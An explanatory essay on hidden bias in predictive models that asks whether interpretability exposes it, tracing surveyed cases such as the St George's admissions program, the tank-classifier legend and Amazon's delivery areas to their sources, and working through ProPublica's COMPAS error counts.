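# Hidden Bias in Predictive Models and Whether Interpretability Exposes It

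## Predictive models, hidden bias and the case for interpretability

A predictive model is a computer program that turns facts about a case into a score or a class. Banks use such models to predict whether applicants will repay loans, hospitals to predict which patients are at risk, and courts to predict who may offend again. Most of these models learn their rules from records of past cases instead of getting them from a programmer, and the rules are often hard for anyone to read. Hidden bias is a systematic fault in a model's predictions that doesn't show up in its accuracy figures and that its users don't notice. Interpretability is, roughly, how well a person can understand how a model gets from facts to prediction. Surveys of interpretable machine learning commonly argue that people need interpretability to catch hidden bias. This claim is partly about models and partly about people,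 and both parts can be tested.

### Learning from past cases

Suppose a lender has several thousand old loan files, each recording what the borrower put on the form (income, debts, missed payments, address) and what happened later. A learning algorithm searches for a rule that predicts the outcome from the form with as few errors as possible, and the lender then applies the rule to new applicants. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, stress that this works only because patterns connect the outcome to things the lender can observe, and that such patterns belong to a particular population. A pattern found in one town may not hold in the next.

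To check the rule, the lender keeps some files out of the training, say 1,000, and counts how often the model's prediction matches what happened. The share of correct predictions is the test accuracy, which is easy to misread. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts that nobody will have a fatal traffic accident next year. It is almost always right but useless for assessing risk. The lender has a milder version of this problem. If 800 of the 1,000 borrowers repaid, a rule that approves everyone is 80% accurate.

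Suppose the lender's model does better than that and predicts 900 of the 1,000 correctly. The table splits this invented test set by the side of town where the borrowers live.

| Borrowers | Flagged as risky | Passed as safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| East side, defaulted | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| East side, repaid | 40 | 360 | 400 |
| West side, defaulted | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| West side, repaid | 10 | 390 | 400 |

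In each group, one borrower in five defaulted, and the model's predictions are correct for 450 people out of 500. The model is equally accurate for both groups, but it makes different kinds of errors in each.

The false positive rate is the share of people without the bad outcome whom the model flags. It is 10% in the east (40 of the 400 who repaid) and 2.5% in the west (10 of 400). The false negative rate is the share of people with the bad outcome whom the model doesn't flag, which is 10% in the east and 40% in the west. Predictive value is the share of a model's predictions that came true. Among borrowers flagged as "risky", 69% in the east (90 of 130) and 86% in the west (60 of 70) defaulted. The "safe" label was correct for 97% of the borrowers who received it in the east and 91% in the west.

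So a reliable borrower from the east side is four times as likely to be refused as one from the west side, and no accuracy figure shows this. To detect it, the lender needs outcomes and addresses, but no knowledge of how the model works.

### Three faults under one name

Researchers use "bias" to mean several things, which causes much confusion. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) covers three of these meanings in one short section of examples.

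The table shows a group disparity, which is a difference between social groups in a model's scores, decisions or errors. It matters most where the groups differ in a protected attribute, a trait such as race or sex on which the law forbids or limits discrimination. Side of town is not a protected attribute, but in a segregated town an address is a good proxy for race, so a lender who deletes race from the files may leave most of the information about race in them. A disparity alone does not show whether anyone has acted wrongly. Barocas and colleagues reduce the many statistical definitions of fairness to three, which are mutually exclusive, and hold that none is enough to conclude that a model is fair.

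Reliance on a spurious cue is a different fault, and it need not involve social groups. In his essay *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, the computer scientist Zachary Lipton imagines a set of pictures in which the only orange objects are basketballs. An image classifier may learn to label every orange object a basketball, and it will score well even on pictures held out of the training, because those contain no other orange objects either. A lender's model might rely on a form number in the same way. If one branch used an old form mainly for customers whom the manager already doubted, the form number would predict default equally well in the training and test files, until the branch threw the old forms away. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of such failures, describes a spurious correlation as an apparent relationship that is coincidental or that some outside variable produces.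 *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that researchers mostly use these terms informally, and bases its own definition on an unintended solution that still performs well on the training data. The usual test misses such a solution because the test files come from the same source as the training files, so the cue works in both.

Two equally accurate models can also disagree arbitrarily, so whether a person is refused can depend on which model is used. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) measures this disagreement in two ways, by comparing the most accurate model found with every other model whose error rate is within a small margin of it. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that would change after switching to a single competing model. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction would change under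 at least one competing model. On a ProPublica dataset of criminal defendants, a model only 1% less accurate than the best one gave a different prediction for over 17% of people, and the choice of model affected 44%.

When two models give different answers to a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is wrong, so their disagreements cannot outnumber their combined errors. If *R* is the best model's error rate and *ε* is how far a competing model's error rate may exceed it, discrepancy is at most 2*R* + *ε*. Two loan models that are each 90% accurate could therefore disagree about as many as 200 of the 1,000 borrowers. In medicine, too, developers typically deploy one model without considering equally valid alternatives, some of which would give the same patient a different prediction, according to *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025).

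Disagreement between models does not seem to be bias in the strict sense. When two models disagree about a person, one of them is wrong, but the errors need not consistently disadvantage anyone in particular. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, classify such disagreement as arbitrariness. Guidotti and colleagues leave the question open, writing that credit scorers that rate the same consumer very differently either have a "very different and undisclosed bias" or are highly arbitrary.

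The distinction matters because each fault requires different evidence. Counting outcomes by group reveals a disparity. Reliance on a spurious cue concerns which inputs drive the predictions, so interpretability is most obviously useful there. Arbitrary disagreement between models can be found only by training a second model, because even a perfect explanation of the first would not reveal it.

### Two routes to interpretability

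Researchers call a model a black box when the person judging it cannot see how it works. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) points out that this can happen either because the calculations are too complicated for a human to understand or because the owner keeps them secret. Publishing the model removes the secrecy but does little to make a neural network with millions of parameters understandable.

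One route to interpretability is to build a model simple enough to read. Guidotti and colleagues name decision trees, lists of if-then rules and linear models as the recognised kinds. A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = *a* + *k*₁*x*₁ + *k*₂*x*₂ + … + *k*ₙ*x*ₙ

The lender's version could be a scorecard that adds three points for each missed payment and one point for every tenth of income that goes on debts, with applicants refused at eight points. A clerk can work out the score by hand and see at once whether it uses the address.

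Lipton objects that a linear model with enough inputs, or a deep enough tree, is too complex for anyone to follow and may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Individual weights can also mislead. In his example, the weight that ties vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and weak immunity. Nor does a scorecard show the consequences of using it, so the clerk could know every line and still not know that reliable borrowers in the east get four times as many refusals.

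The other route leaves the black box as it is and uses a separate method to explain its predictions after training, which is called post hoc explanation. One common form is feature attribution, which assigns each input a number for its contribution to a prediction (missed payments raised this applicant's predicted risk by so much, income lowered it by so much). Another is a surrogate model, a simple model that an analyst fits to imitate the black box and then reads in its place. The lender keeps whatever accuracy the complex model has, but the explanation may not reflect how the model actually reached its prediction, as Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) acknowledge in their survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin considers this drawback decisive where the stakes are high. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*,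 Rudin (2018) argues that explaining black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practice and that developers should design interpretable models from the start.

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one decision, such as why an applicant was refused, while a global explanation covers the logic of the whole model. An applicant who wants to contest a refusal needs a local explanation. But a pattern across the east side involves many decisions, so a single local explanation could be correct without showing it.

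The standard measure of a surrogate's quality is fidelity, or how closely the surrogate matches the black box. Guidotti and colleagues calculate it like accuracy, but with the black box's output in place of the real outcome. High fidelity may be less reassuring than it sounds. A surrogate could copy the lender's black box on every borrower except the 40 reliable east-side borrowers whom the black box wrongly flags, and pass those 40 as safe. It would agree with the black box on 960 of 1,000 cases, a fidelity of 96%, and its accuracy would be 94%, higher than the black box's. Anyone who studied it in place of the black box would find an east-side false positive rate of zero.

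### The surveys' argument

Three surveys popularized the case for interpretability. Guidotti and colleagues warn that handing decisions to black boxes without any possibility of interpretation "can create discrimination and trust issues", and support the warning with a list of cases. Adadi and Berrada (2018), in *Peeking Inside the Black-Box*, call the lack of transparency a key impediment to the use of AI and see substantial promise in explainable AI (XAI) for improving trust. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, give three reasons for designing models with interpretability in mind, the first being that it helps detect and correct bias in the training data. They also match each goal of XAI to an audience, which for fairness is regulators and the people whom the decisions affect.

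Later surveys make much the same argument. Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2021) call explanations "fundamental to unveil possible biases" in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models*, and Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) still list trust, fairness and accountability among their benefits.

Pulled apart, the argument contains four claims.

1. Opaque models hide bias. If so, serious faults should survive longer in black boxes than in models that people can read. Guidotti and colleagues themselves concede that automated discrimination does not require a black box, and mention a medical school's admissions program from the 1970s and 1980s.
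2. People who cannot see a model's reasons trust it too much or too little. This is a claim about behaviour, and experiments can check it.
3. Explanations reveal the bias. Here the comparison matters. If someone has already found a disparity by counting outcomes, an explanation that confirms it has revealed nothing, though it may still help to locate the cause.
4. Users and regulators act on what the explanation reveals.

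The practical conclusion needs all of them, or at least the last two. There were early signs that the third was doubtful. In the abstract of *Explaining Explanations*, Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) call explanations important for ensuring fairness and identifying bias, but observe that nobody assesses them systematically. More recently, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) faults Adadi and Berrada for not noting that post hoc methods with black-box access cannot reliably certify that a model is fair.

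The second claim depends on what "trust" means. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) note that papers on explainable AI constantly cite trust as a motive but seldom explain how their methods are supposed to produce it. On their account, a person can trust a model only if they stand to lose something. A loan officer risks a default, and an applicant risks an undeserved refusal. Each trusts the model by accepting that risk in the belief that the model will do what they expect. That belief can be wrong. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) adopts a definition on which trust is warranted when the model's trustworthiness causes it. An officer who relies on a good model because its screen looks professional has roughly the right amount of trust, but that trust is unwarranted because the officer would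 rely just as much on a bad model that looked the same.

Warranted trust can also vary from case to case within one model. Jacovi and colleagues describe a model that does no better than a coin toss overall but is right more often about some kinds of people than others. An explanation that reveals this pattern does not change the model's accuracy, but it helps the user know which predictions to trust more. Similarly, if the loan officer knows that the "safe" label is correct for 97% of easterners and 91% of westerners, she should trust it slightly more for easterners. By this standard, an explanation fails if it makes people more comfortable with every prediction, including the bad ones.

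### Lipton's objection

Lipton doubts that "interpretability" has a single meaning. In the literature, he finds researchers who want it for trust, for clues about causes, for assurance that a model will work in new conditions, for extra information, and for fair decisions. These aims differ and sometimes conflict, and a method that serves one may do nothing for another. His first example is trust. If trust means confidence that a model will perform well, then a sufficiently accurate model is already trustworthy and interpretability serves no purpose. If it means something else, researchers should say what. A police force might reasonably trust a model to forecast recorded crime accurately but not to allow for racial bias in the records.

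The surveys suggest that papers often don't make their own aims clear, so using a broad term can do harm. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, who cite Lipton and sort the field's aims into nine, report that almost none of the papers they reviewed fully agree on what an explainable model should achieve. Five years later, Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Explain to Question not to Justify*, still complained of "divergent and incompatible goals". They divide the field into explanations that serve human values and those that validate the model, and consider the second kind under-explored. Finding hidden bias depends heavily on the second kind.

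This confusion is a particular problem for bias. Lipton warns that developers who tune explanations to satisfy an audience may, deliberately or not, produce plausible but misleading accounts, much as admissions officers have cited "leadership" or "originality" to explain decisions that disguised racial or gender discrimination. He asks anyone who offers a post hoc explanation to set a clear objective and show evidence that the explanation achieves it. For hidden bias, the objective is that the explanation should help a person find a fault they would have missed with only the predictions and outcomes.

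## The cases that surveys list, traced to their sources

Guidotti and colleagues illustrate the dangers of black boxes with seven examples they call "real cases". These are a medical school's admissions program, the COMPAS crime-risk score, a study of word associations in text, Amazon's same-day delivery areas, credit scores that differ between bureaus, a military tank detector, and a classifier of wolves and huskies. Only four were systems that organisations used on real people. People discovered the problems in those four by changing an answer on a screen, counting outcomes, drawing a map or comparing scores, rather than by using an explanation method.

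### St George's Hospital Medical School

The oldest case on the list is also one of the best documented. In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's in London, began writing a program to do the first sift of applications, a job he knew well as an assessor. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, the school had about 2,500 applicants a year and rejected three-quarters of them on the written form alone. About 70% of those it interviewed got an offer, so the first sift largely determined who got in. Franglen wanted to save time and hoped a program would be more consistent than the staff.

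The Commission for Racial Equality, which then enforced Britain's race relations law, later reported that Franglen had observed the selectors' decisions over a number of years and adjusted the program to mimic them. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) quotes the passage. To match the selectors' decisions, Franglen gave negative weights to "female" and "non-Caucasian". The national application form didn't ask about race, so the school deduced it from surname and place of birth.

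Stella Lowry and Gordon Macpherson reported in *A Blot on the Profession* (*British Medical Journal*, 1988) that by 1979 the program's scores had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings, and that by 1982 the program did all the initial selection. The school's administrators took the correlation as proof that the program could replace the panel. But the correlation is a kind of fidelity, measuring how closely the program matches the panel rather than how closely a model matches a black box. When a program copies a biased panel, copying the bias raises the correlation.

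Lowry and Macpherson concluded that the program was "merely reflecting" a bias already in the system, but its agreement with the panel can't show that on its own. They report that as many as 60 of 2,000 applicants a year (3%) may have lost an interview purely because of their sex or race. If the program and the panel agreed on 90–95% of applicants, as IEEE Spectrum reports, they disagreed on 100 to 200 a year. Those could include all 60, even if the panel had been perfectly fair. Franglen's method is better evidence that the bias came from the panel, because he set the program's weights by watching what the selectors did.

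Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, gives a first-hand account of the discovery in *A Racist Episode – A Necessary Reminder* (2020). He recalls noticing a handwritten number on the forms of students he interviewed, and writing four letters to the dean asking how the school selected people. He got one reply, which didn't address his concerns. The dean also told him, in a corridor, that he wouldn't understand the computer program.

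In November 1986 Collier walked past an open office door and saw an administrator, William Evans, entering applications. The screen had questions about the applicant's sex and ethnicity. Collier asked him to make the applicant on the screen male and Caucasian, and the score was 19. He then asked him to change the applicant to female and non-Caucasian, and the score rose to 37. Higher scores were worse, and Evans explained that the first candidate would get an interview and the second a rejection. Franglen happened to come in, and replied "It used to be worse" when Collier told him that the program was illegal.

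IEEE Spectrum reports penalties of 15 points for a non-European name and an average of three for women. Together they equal the 18-point gap that Collier saw, although IEEE Spectrum describes the points as deductions from a score where higher was better. The match lends some support to Collier's account, which was published 34 years after the event.

Collier's test needed no outcome records or access to the code. He kept one applicant's qualifications the same and changed only race and sex, which shouldn't have affected the score. Because he changed both at once, he couldn't tell from the two scores how much each contributed, but Evans told him that the program gave a much larger penalty for race than for sex.

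Counting outcomes would have been much harder, because nobody recorded applicants' race. The available figures made the school look good. Lowry and Macpherson note that 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at the Westminster Medical School. But selection is hard to judge from these percentages without knowing how many applicants had such names. The Commission therefore recommended adding a question about racial origin to the application form.

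People inside the school had known about the problem for years. Evans raised it in 1984, and according to a confidential memo that Collier quotes, his line manager told him to keep it quiet "lest Dr Collier should hear of it". Collier also says that a senior committee reviewed the program before the school formally adopted it and saw nothing wrong. IEEE Spectrum reports that a review took place later, after some staff became worried about the lack of diversity among successful applicants. Those reviewers noticed the rules about names and birthplaces, but Franglen assured them that the rules came from past admissions data and would make only a marginal difference.

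The two accounts also disagree about what prompted the complaint. In IEEE Spectrum's version, the lecturers had heard about the internal review, whereas Collier remembers the complaint coming about by chance. In both versions, staff had looked at the program and let it keep running. Lowry and Macpherson make it a major criticism of the school that many of the staff had no idea what the program contained, and that those who did know failed to report the bias.

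The day after his discovery, Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke wrote to the Commission. The Commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination but served no formal notice. Its report came out on 25 February 1988, and four days later a minister told Parliament that the school accepted the allegations as proven and had revised its admissions procedures, according to Hansard's *St George's Medical School* (1988). The school offered places to three people it had rejected. Collier's colleagues ostracised him and told him that he had lost any chance of a professorship, but he became a professor several years later and eventually received a public apology.

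This case fits the surveys' argument poorly, because the program was simple enough to read and people who knew about its penalties did nothing. Applicants and most of the staff didn't know about the bias because it was kept secret, and complexity had little to do with it. Readability did help once an outside body with legal powers got involved, because the program contained a list of weights, which a human panel with the same prejudices would not have left. IEEE Spectrum argues that discrimination was rampant at British universities and that St George's was caught only because it had written its discrimination into a program, which gave the Commission concrete evidence.

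### The tank that probably never was

The tank story never happened, though it would be a clear example of a spurious cue. In Guidotti and colleagues' version, the military trained a classifier to tell enemy tanks from friendly ones. It scored well on the test set but very badly in the field, and it later turned out that the enemy photos had been taken on overcast days and the friendly ones on sunny days.

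The independent writer Gwern Branwen spent years looking for the source of the tank story. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects about two dozen versions, which disagree about almost everything. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart published one of the earliest in 1992. In their version, set in the early days of neural networks, the army photographed the same woods with and without tanks. A network trained on the photos learned to recognise shadows, because the photos with tanks were taken on a sunny day. The brothers called the story a "legend", but Hubert Dreyfus omitted that word when he retold it in a book the same year.

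By 1998 the weather in the story had reversed, and the tanks appeared on cloudy days. A web page by Neil Fraser set that version in the Pentagon in the 1980s, with 200 photographs, half of them locked in a vault for testing. In a version told in a 2002 lecture at Rice University, the classifier controlled unmanned Gulf War tanks, which sat idle in sunshine and fired wildly in haze. Later versions replaced some of the tanks with plywood cutouts, or contrasted NATO tanks in Arizona with Warsaw Pact tanks on the winter steppes. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, attributed the error to two rolls of film that a laboratory had developed differently. One man recalled that in 1984 he had heard a version about pigeons.

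In 1962–63, Laveen Kanal and colleagues at Philco-Ford did build a layered classifier to find tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal recalled in 1991 that it worked well enough for the US Army to classify the final reports. Branwen points out that an early report on the project describes a processing step that removes overall brightness from the images, which would have made the mistake in the legend unlikely.

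The legend probably began with a question from the audience. In 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin wrote in an email that he had heard a talk on training a network to detect tanks, at a meeting in Los Angeles about half a century earlier. He recalled standing up and saying that the picture with tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the one without on a cloudy day, so the network might only have learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Fredkin doesn't say that anyone checked. In Branwen's reconstruction, the talk was about Kanal's work, and people who repeated the question gradually turned it into a finding.

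That reconstruction is partly guesswork, because Fredkin didn't name the speaker and was remembering a remark from 50 years before. It can't be ruled out that some army laboratory made such a mistake, particularly since some of the research was secret. But the citations that Branwen followed lead to other retellings or stop, and no version gives all three of the researchers' names, the laboratory and the date, so "probably never happened" seems fair.

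Even as a parable, the story isn't much of an argument for interpretability. In most versions, the classifier fails on new photographs, and then somebody looks at the old ones and notices the weather. Nobody explains the model's predictions. Minsky told a better-attested story of the same kind, about a friend in Italy whose machine could tell Bach's chorales from those of conservatory students. Minsky also found the cue by studying the data, when he looked through the scores and saw that the two sets had different notes in the corner of the page. His friend checked and confirmed this.

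The fault is real, but the measured cases are less dramatic. Branwen cites a 2011 study in which Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros trained image classifiers on one collection of pictures and tested them on another. A "car" classifier scored 57% on pictures from the collection it was trained on and 36% on pictures from the other. It had learned something about cars, along with something that didn't carry over to the other collection.

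### Amazon's delivery areas

According to Guidotti and colleagues, the software that chose the areas for Amazon's free same-day delivery in 2016 unintentionally excluded minority neighbourhoods, often when every surrounding neighbourhood was served. They cite a Tech Insider article on how algorithms can be racist, but the original investigation was Bloomberg's. In April 2016, Bloomberg reporters David Ingold and Spencer Soper compared the postcodes where Amazon offered the service with census figures on race in six large US cities. In Boston, the service covered the areas around the largely black neighbourhood of Roxbury but not Roxbury itself. In Atlanta, Chicago, Dallas and Washington, black residents were about half as likely as white residents to live in an eligible area.

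This was the simplest kind of outcome audit, because anyone could look up the outcome on a map. Amazon replied that it did not consider race and that it chose areas by factors such as the number of Prime subscribers and the distance to a warehouse. It soon extended the service to Roxbury and the excluded parts of New York and Chicago.

The case clearly shows a group disparity, but it is less clear that it involves a predictive model, since a manager with a list of subscribers could have drawn much the same map by hand. Amazon's reply was a useful kind of explanation because it pointed to subscriber density, a likely proxy for race. But the company offered it only after journalists had found the disparity.

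### Credit scores that disagree

In the credit example, the scores from Experian, TransUnion and Equifax differed by at least 50 points for 29% of 500,000 consumer records, a gap large enough to cost a borrower tens of thousands of dollars over the life of a mortgage. Guidotti and colleagues call the three companies "major US banks", but they are credit bureaus, which *Credit Scores* (2024) describes as private corporations that collect records of consumer loans from lenders. Banks rely on the bureaus' files and scores when deciding whether to lend.

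If a woman has two credit cards and one of the card companies reports to only two of the three bureaus, the third bureau will have a thinner file on her, and the same formula will usually give her a different score there. The survey's numbers match those in a 2002 study by the Consumer Federation of America and the National Credit Reporting Association, which compared the three bureaus' scores for about half a million files. At the time, all three bureaus used scoring formulas from one company, Fair Isaac, and the study traced much of the variation to differences in the records.

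The survey considers hidden bias and arbitrariness, but not the more mundane possibility that the files differ. Marx and colleagues measured disagreement between models that were given the same facts. When the facts differ as well, even a perfect explanation of the scoring formula would miss the cause, and someone would have to compare the three files.

A 50-point gap also doesn't show which of the scores is wrong. *Credit Scores* finds that conventional scores put 41% of consumers in a risk category that doesn't match their actual probability of default, and that the errors are worse among people with low scores. This is stronger evidence of a fault than any disagreement between bureaus, but it isn't evidence of bias against a protected group.

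### Word associations

The "study at Princeton" on the list is a paper that Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan published in *Science* in 2017. They tested whether ordinary text carries the associations that psychologists find in people. They used word vectors, which are lists of numbers that a program learns for each word from the words that appear near it. Words that occur in similar contexts get vectors that point in similar directions, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures that similarity.

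For each name *w*, they compared its average similarity to a set *A* of pleasant words with its average similarity to a set *B* of unpleasant ones:

*s*(*w*) = mean of cos(*w*, *a*) over *A* − mean of cos(*w*, *b*) over *B*

A name whose average similarity is 0.20 to the pleasant words and 0.15 to the unpleasant ones scores 0.05. Caliskan and colleagues found that names common among white Americans had a higher average score than names common among black Americans, by a margin far too large to attribute to chance.

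The result is solid, but it concerns patterns in text and the vectors a program learned from that text, not decisions about people. Guidotti and colleagues reasonably say only that models for opinion or sentiment mining could "possibly" inherit the prejudice. Showing that a particular model does would take a further test, such as giving it the same sentence with different names.

The method is still of interest because it comes closer to inspecting a model than anything else on the list. The researchers worked directly on numbers that a program had learned, but they already knew what to look for because the psychologists had supplied the word lists. Confirming a suspected association this way is much easier than finding one that nobody had thought of.

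### Amazon's recruiting tool

Later lists often add the case of Amazon's hiring models, which became public too late for the 2018 survey. In October 2018 Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters reported that Amazon had spent several years building models to rate job applicants' CVs from one to five stars. The models learned from CVs the company had received over the previous ten years, most of them from men. By 2015 the company had realised that the ratings for software developers and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges.

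Dastin relied on five unnamed people who had worked on the project or knew about it. They told him that recruiters looked at the ratings but never relied on them alone. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. The company disbanded the team by the start of 2017, so the tool never went into full service.

An explanation of the model may have helped expose the bias in this case. To learn that a model penalises one particular word, someone would probably have to read the weights or change the word and watch the score. But the article doesn't describe how the engineers checked, and they may have noticed the skewed ratings first and looked for the words afterwards.

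The engineers edited the models to treat those two terms neutrally, but couldn't be sure that the models wouldn't find other ways to favour men. The terms were evidence that the models had a problem. Because CVs contain many other proxies for sex, neutralising these two did not show that the problem was gone.

### What happened when surveys copied the cases

The St George's paragraph in the 2018 survey closely resembles a passage in *Observing and Recommending from a Social Web with Biases* (Staab, Stalla-Bourdillon and Carmichael, 2016). Both describe a program from "the 1970s and 1980s", forms with no reference to ethnicity, and a finding that the program would "unfairly discriminate". The wording is close enough to suggest copying or a shared source, though it proves neither. The 2016 paper correctly says that the applicants were applying to the medical school, but it misnames the official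 body as the Commission for Racial Inequality. The 2018 survey wrongly calls the applicants "job applicants".

A few months later, the same Italian group published a tidier list in *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues, 2018). They correctly call the three companies credit bureaus and leave out the tanks, but keep the "job applicants". They also change the survey's claim that language models have "a possibility" of inheriting prejudice from text to "a strong chance", without citing new evidence.

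Both lists also imply that the St George's program inferred applicants' sex, as well as their race, from surnames and birthplaces, but Lowry and Macpherson say this only about race. Even for race, it isn't clear that the program made the inference. Collier saw a screen with questions about sex and ethnicity that Evans could answer either way, which suggests that a person entered the classification and the program applied the penalty. If so, the program discriminated directly on a protected attribute and is a poor example of a model that picks up race through a proxy.

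Other writers have changed the case further. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) presents the old admission files as "training data" that showed the program which characteristics went with admission, as if it had learned the rule by itself, but in the Commission's account Franglen adjusted it by hand. *From job titles to jawlines* (2025) turns the 60 applicants a year who may have missed an interview into as many as 60 people denied admission. At the school's usual rate, about three in ten would have got no offer even with an interview. A 2017 blog post that Branwen quotes moves the case to St Thomas', a different London hospital, and tells it alongside the tank story as another example of what a neural network might learn. The AI Incident Database reprints Lowry and Macpherson's editorial in full but dates it 1998 instead of 1988.

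The tank story has been repeated in a similar way. *Picasso* (2017), which describes a tool for visualising what image classifiers respond to, uses it as a motivating example. According to Branwen, the tool's developers later showed that covering the sky in a picture of a tank barely affected a modern classifier, while covering the treads did. Buhrmester, Münch and Arens (2019), in *Analysis of Explainers of Black Box Deep Neural Networks for Computer Vision*, repeat the story as fact and list it under "attacks on neural networks", although no version of it involves an attack. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) calls the story "probably apocryphal", citing Branwen's page, but still uses the imaginary classifier to work out what commanders, war crimes investigators and tank crews would each want from an explanation.

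By 2022, descriptions of the cases had shrunk to a sentence or two. In *Interpretation of Black Box NLP Models*, Choudhary, Chatterjee and Saha (2022) misspell COMPAS, call Amazon's same-day delivery "one-day delivery", and present the wolf and husky classifier without mentioning that its makers had deliberately trained it to be bad. They conclude that such cases show the need for interpretable models, which would let people see whether a decision used a protected attribute. Yet journalists had found the disparities in both the COMPAS and Amazon cases without seeing inside either system.

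Many of these errors are harmless. Calling Experian a bank, for example, matters only if the reader tries to work out why its scores differ from Equifax's. In this handful of papers, most of the errors that do affect the argument make a case look more like a learned model hiding a bias until an explanation exposes it. A program that a man tuned by hand is described as one that learned from data, a question at a conference as a military failure, and a fault that researchers planted as one that they discovered.

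The table sorts the seven cases and the recruiting tool by what the original sources support.

| Status | Case | How the fault came to light | What an explanation added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed and shown biased | St George's admissions program | A lecturer asked an administrator to change an applicant's sex and race on screen | The written weights gave the Commission concrete evidence |
| Deployed and shown biased | Amazon's same-day delivery areas (possibly not a predictive model) | Reporters compared the delivery map with census data | Amazon's account of its criteria suggested a cause, after the discovery |
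| Deployed and disputed | COMPAS crime-risk score | Reporters compared scores with later arrests | Nothing at the time of discovery |
| Deployed and disputed | Credit scores from three bureaus (disagreement, with no proven bias) | Researchers compared the scores for the same people | Nothing |
| Not deployed | Word associations in text | Researchers measured the similarity of word vectors | The measurement was itself an inspection of what a program had learned |
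| Not deployed | Amazon's recruiting tool | Amazon's own staff noticed, by a method that Reuters did not describe | Possibly identified the penalised terms |
| Built as a demonstration | Wolf and husky classifier | Its makers planted the fault | Explanations were the subject of the experiment |
| Probably never happened | Tank classifier | A listener raised the possibility at a talk | Nothing |

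## Outcome records: the dispute over the COMPAS crime-risk score

COMPAS is the most closely studied case the surveys list. In 2016 reporters compared its scores with later arrests and concluded that it was biased against black defendants. The company that makes it analyzed the same records and concluded that it was not biased. Both sides' main figures were roughly right. The formula was secret, so outsiders had to argue almost entirely from outcomes.

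### A score with a secret formula

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. In Broward County, Florida, where the reporters got their data, most defendants answer a questionnaire when the jail books them. The software combines their answers with their criminal records and scores their risk of reoffending, violence and failing to appear in court from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 4 count as "low", 5 to 7 as "medium" and 8 to 10 as "high".

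Broward County mainly uses the scores to decide whom to release before trial. Courts elsewhere also use them for sentencing and parole (Rodà, 2025). The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in July 2016 that a judge may consider a COMPAS score at sentencing within limits, according to *Risk/Needs Assessments*, a page by the score's maker, equivant.

Most of the 137 items on the COMPAS questionnaire measure what help a defendant needs and are not used in the risk score, according to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, though many accounts describe all 137 as inputs. The questionnaire has no question about race, so any racial bias would have to come in through proxies. According to ProPublica, the company told the reporters some of the score's inputs, including education and employment, just before they published. It withheld the calculations, which it called proprietary.

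The company, then called Northpointe, now trades as equivant, but the score has kept its name. equivant's *Risk Needs Assessments* page offers COMPAS as part of a "Northpointe Suite", and its *Behind-the-Scenes* describes a newer version, COMPAS-R Core, as the successor to a tool first developed in 1996. COMPAS is still in use. Severson's draft report *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (2026) checks four years of scores from a county jail in New Mexico.

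### Counting errors in Broward County

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation for the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica, described COMPAS as "biased against blacks". A companion article, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, presents the evidence.

The reporters chose Broward County partly because Florida has strong open-records laws. They requested and received the scores of all 18,610 people the county assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. They used names and dates of birth to match these people to the county's court records up to 1 April 2016. They checked 400 of the matches and found that 3.75% were wrong.

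They counted a person as reoffending if he or she was arrested for a new crime within two years, because Northpointe's guide said the score predicted new offences over that period. Traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court hearing did not count. They also grouped "medium" and "high" scores as "higher risk", because the guide said supervising agencies take more interest in both. The table gives their counts for the two largest groups.

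| Defendants | Higher risk | Low risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, reoffended | 1,369 | 532 | 1,901 |
| Black, did not reoffend | 805 | 990 | 1,795 |
| White, reoffended | 505 | 461 | 966 |
| White, did not reoffend | 349 | 1,139 | 1,488 |

Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23% of white defendants (349 of 1,488) as higher risk (false positives). Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk (false negatives). Counting only "high" scores as predictions of crime widened the gap in false positives, with black defendants three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly flagged.

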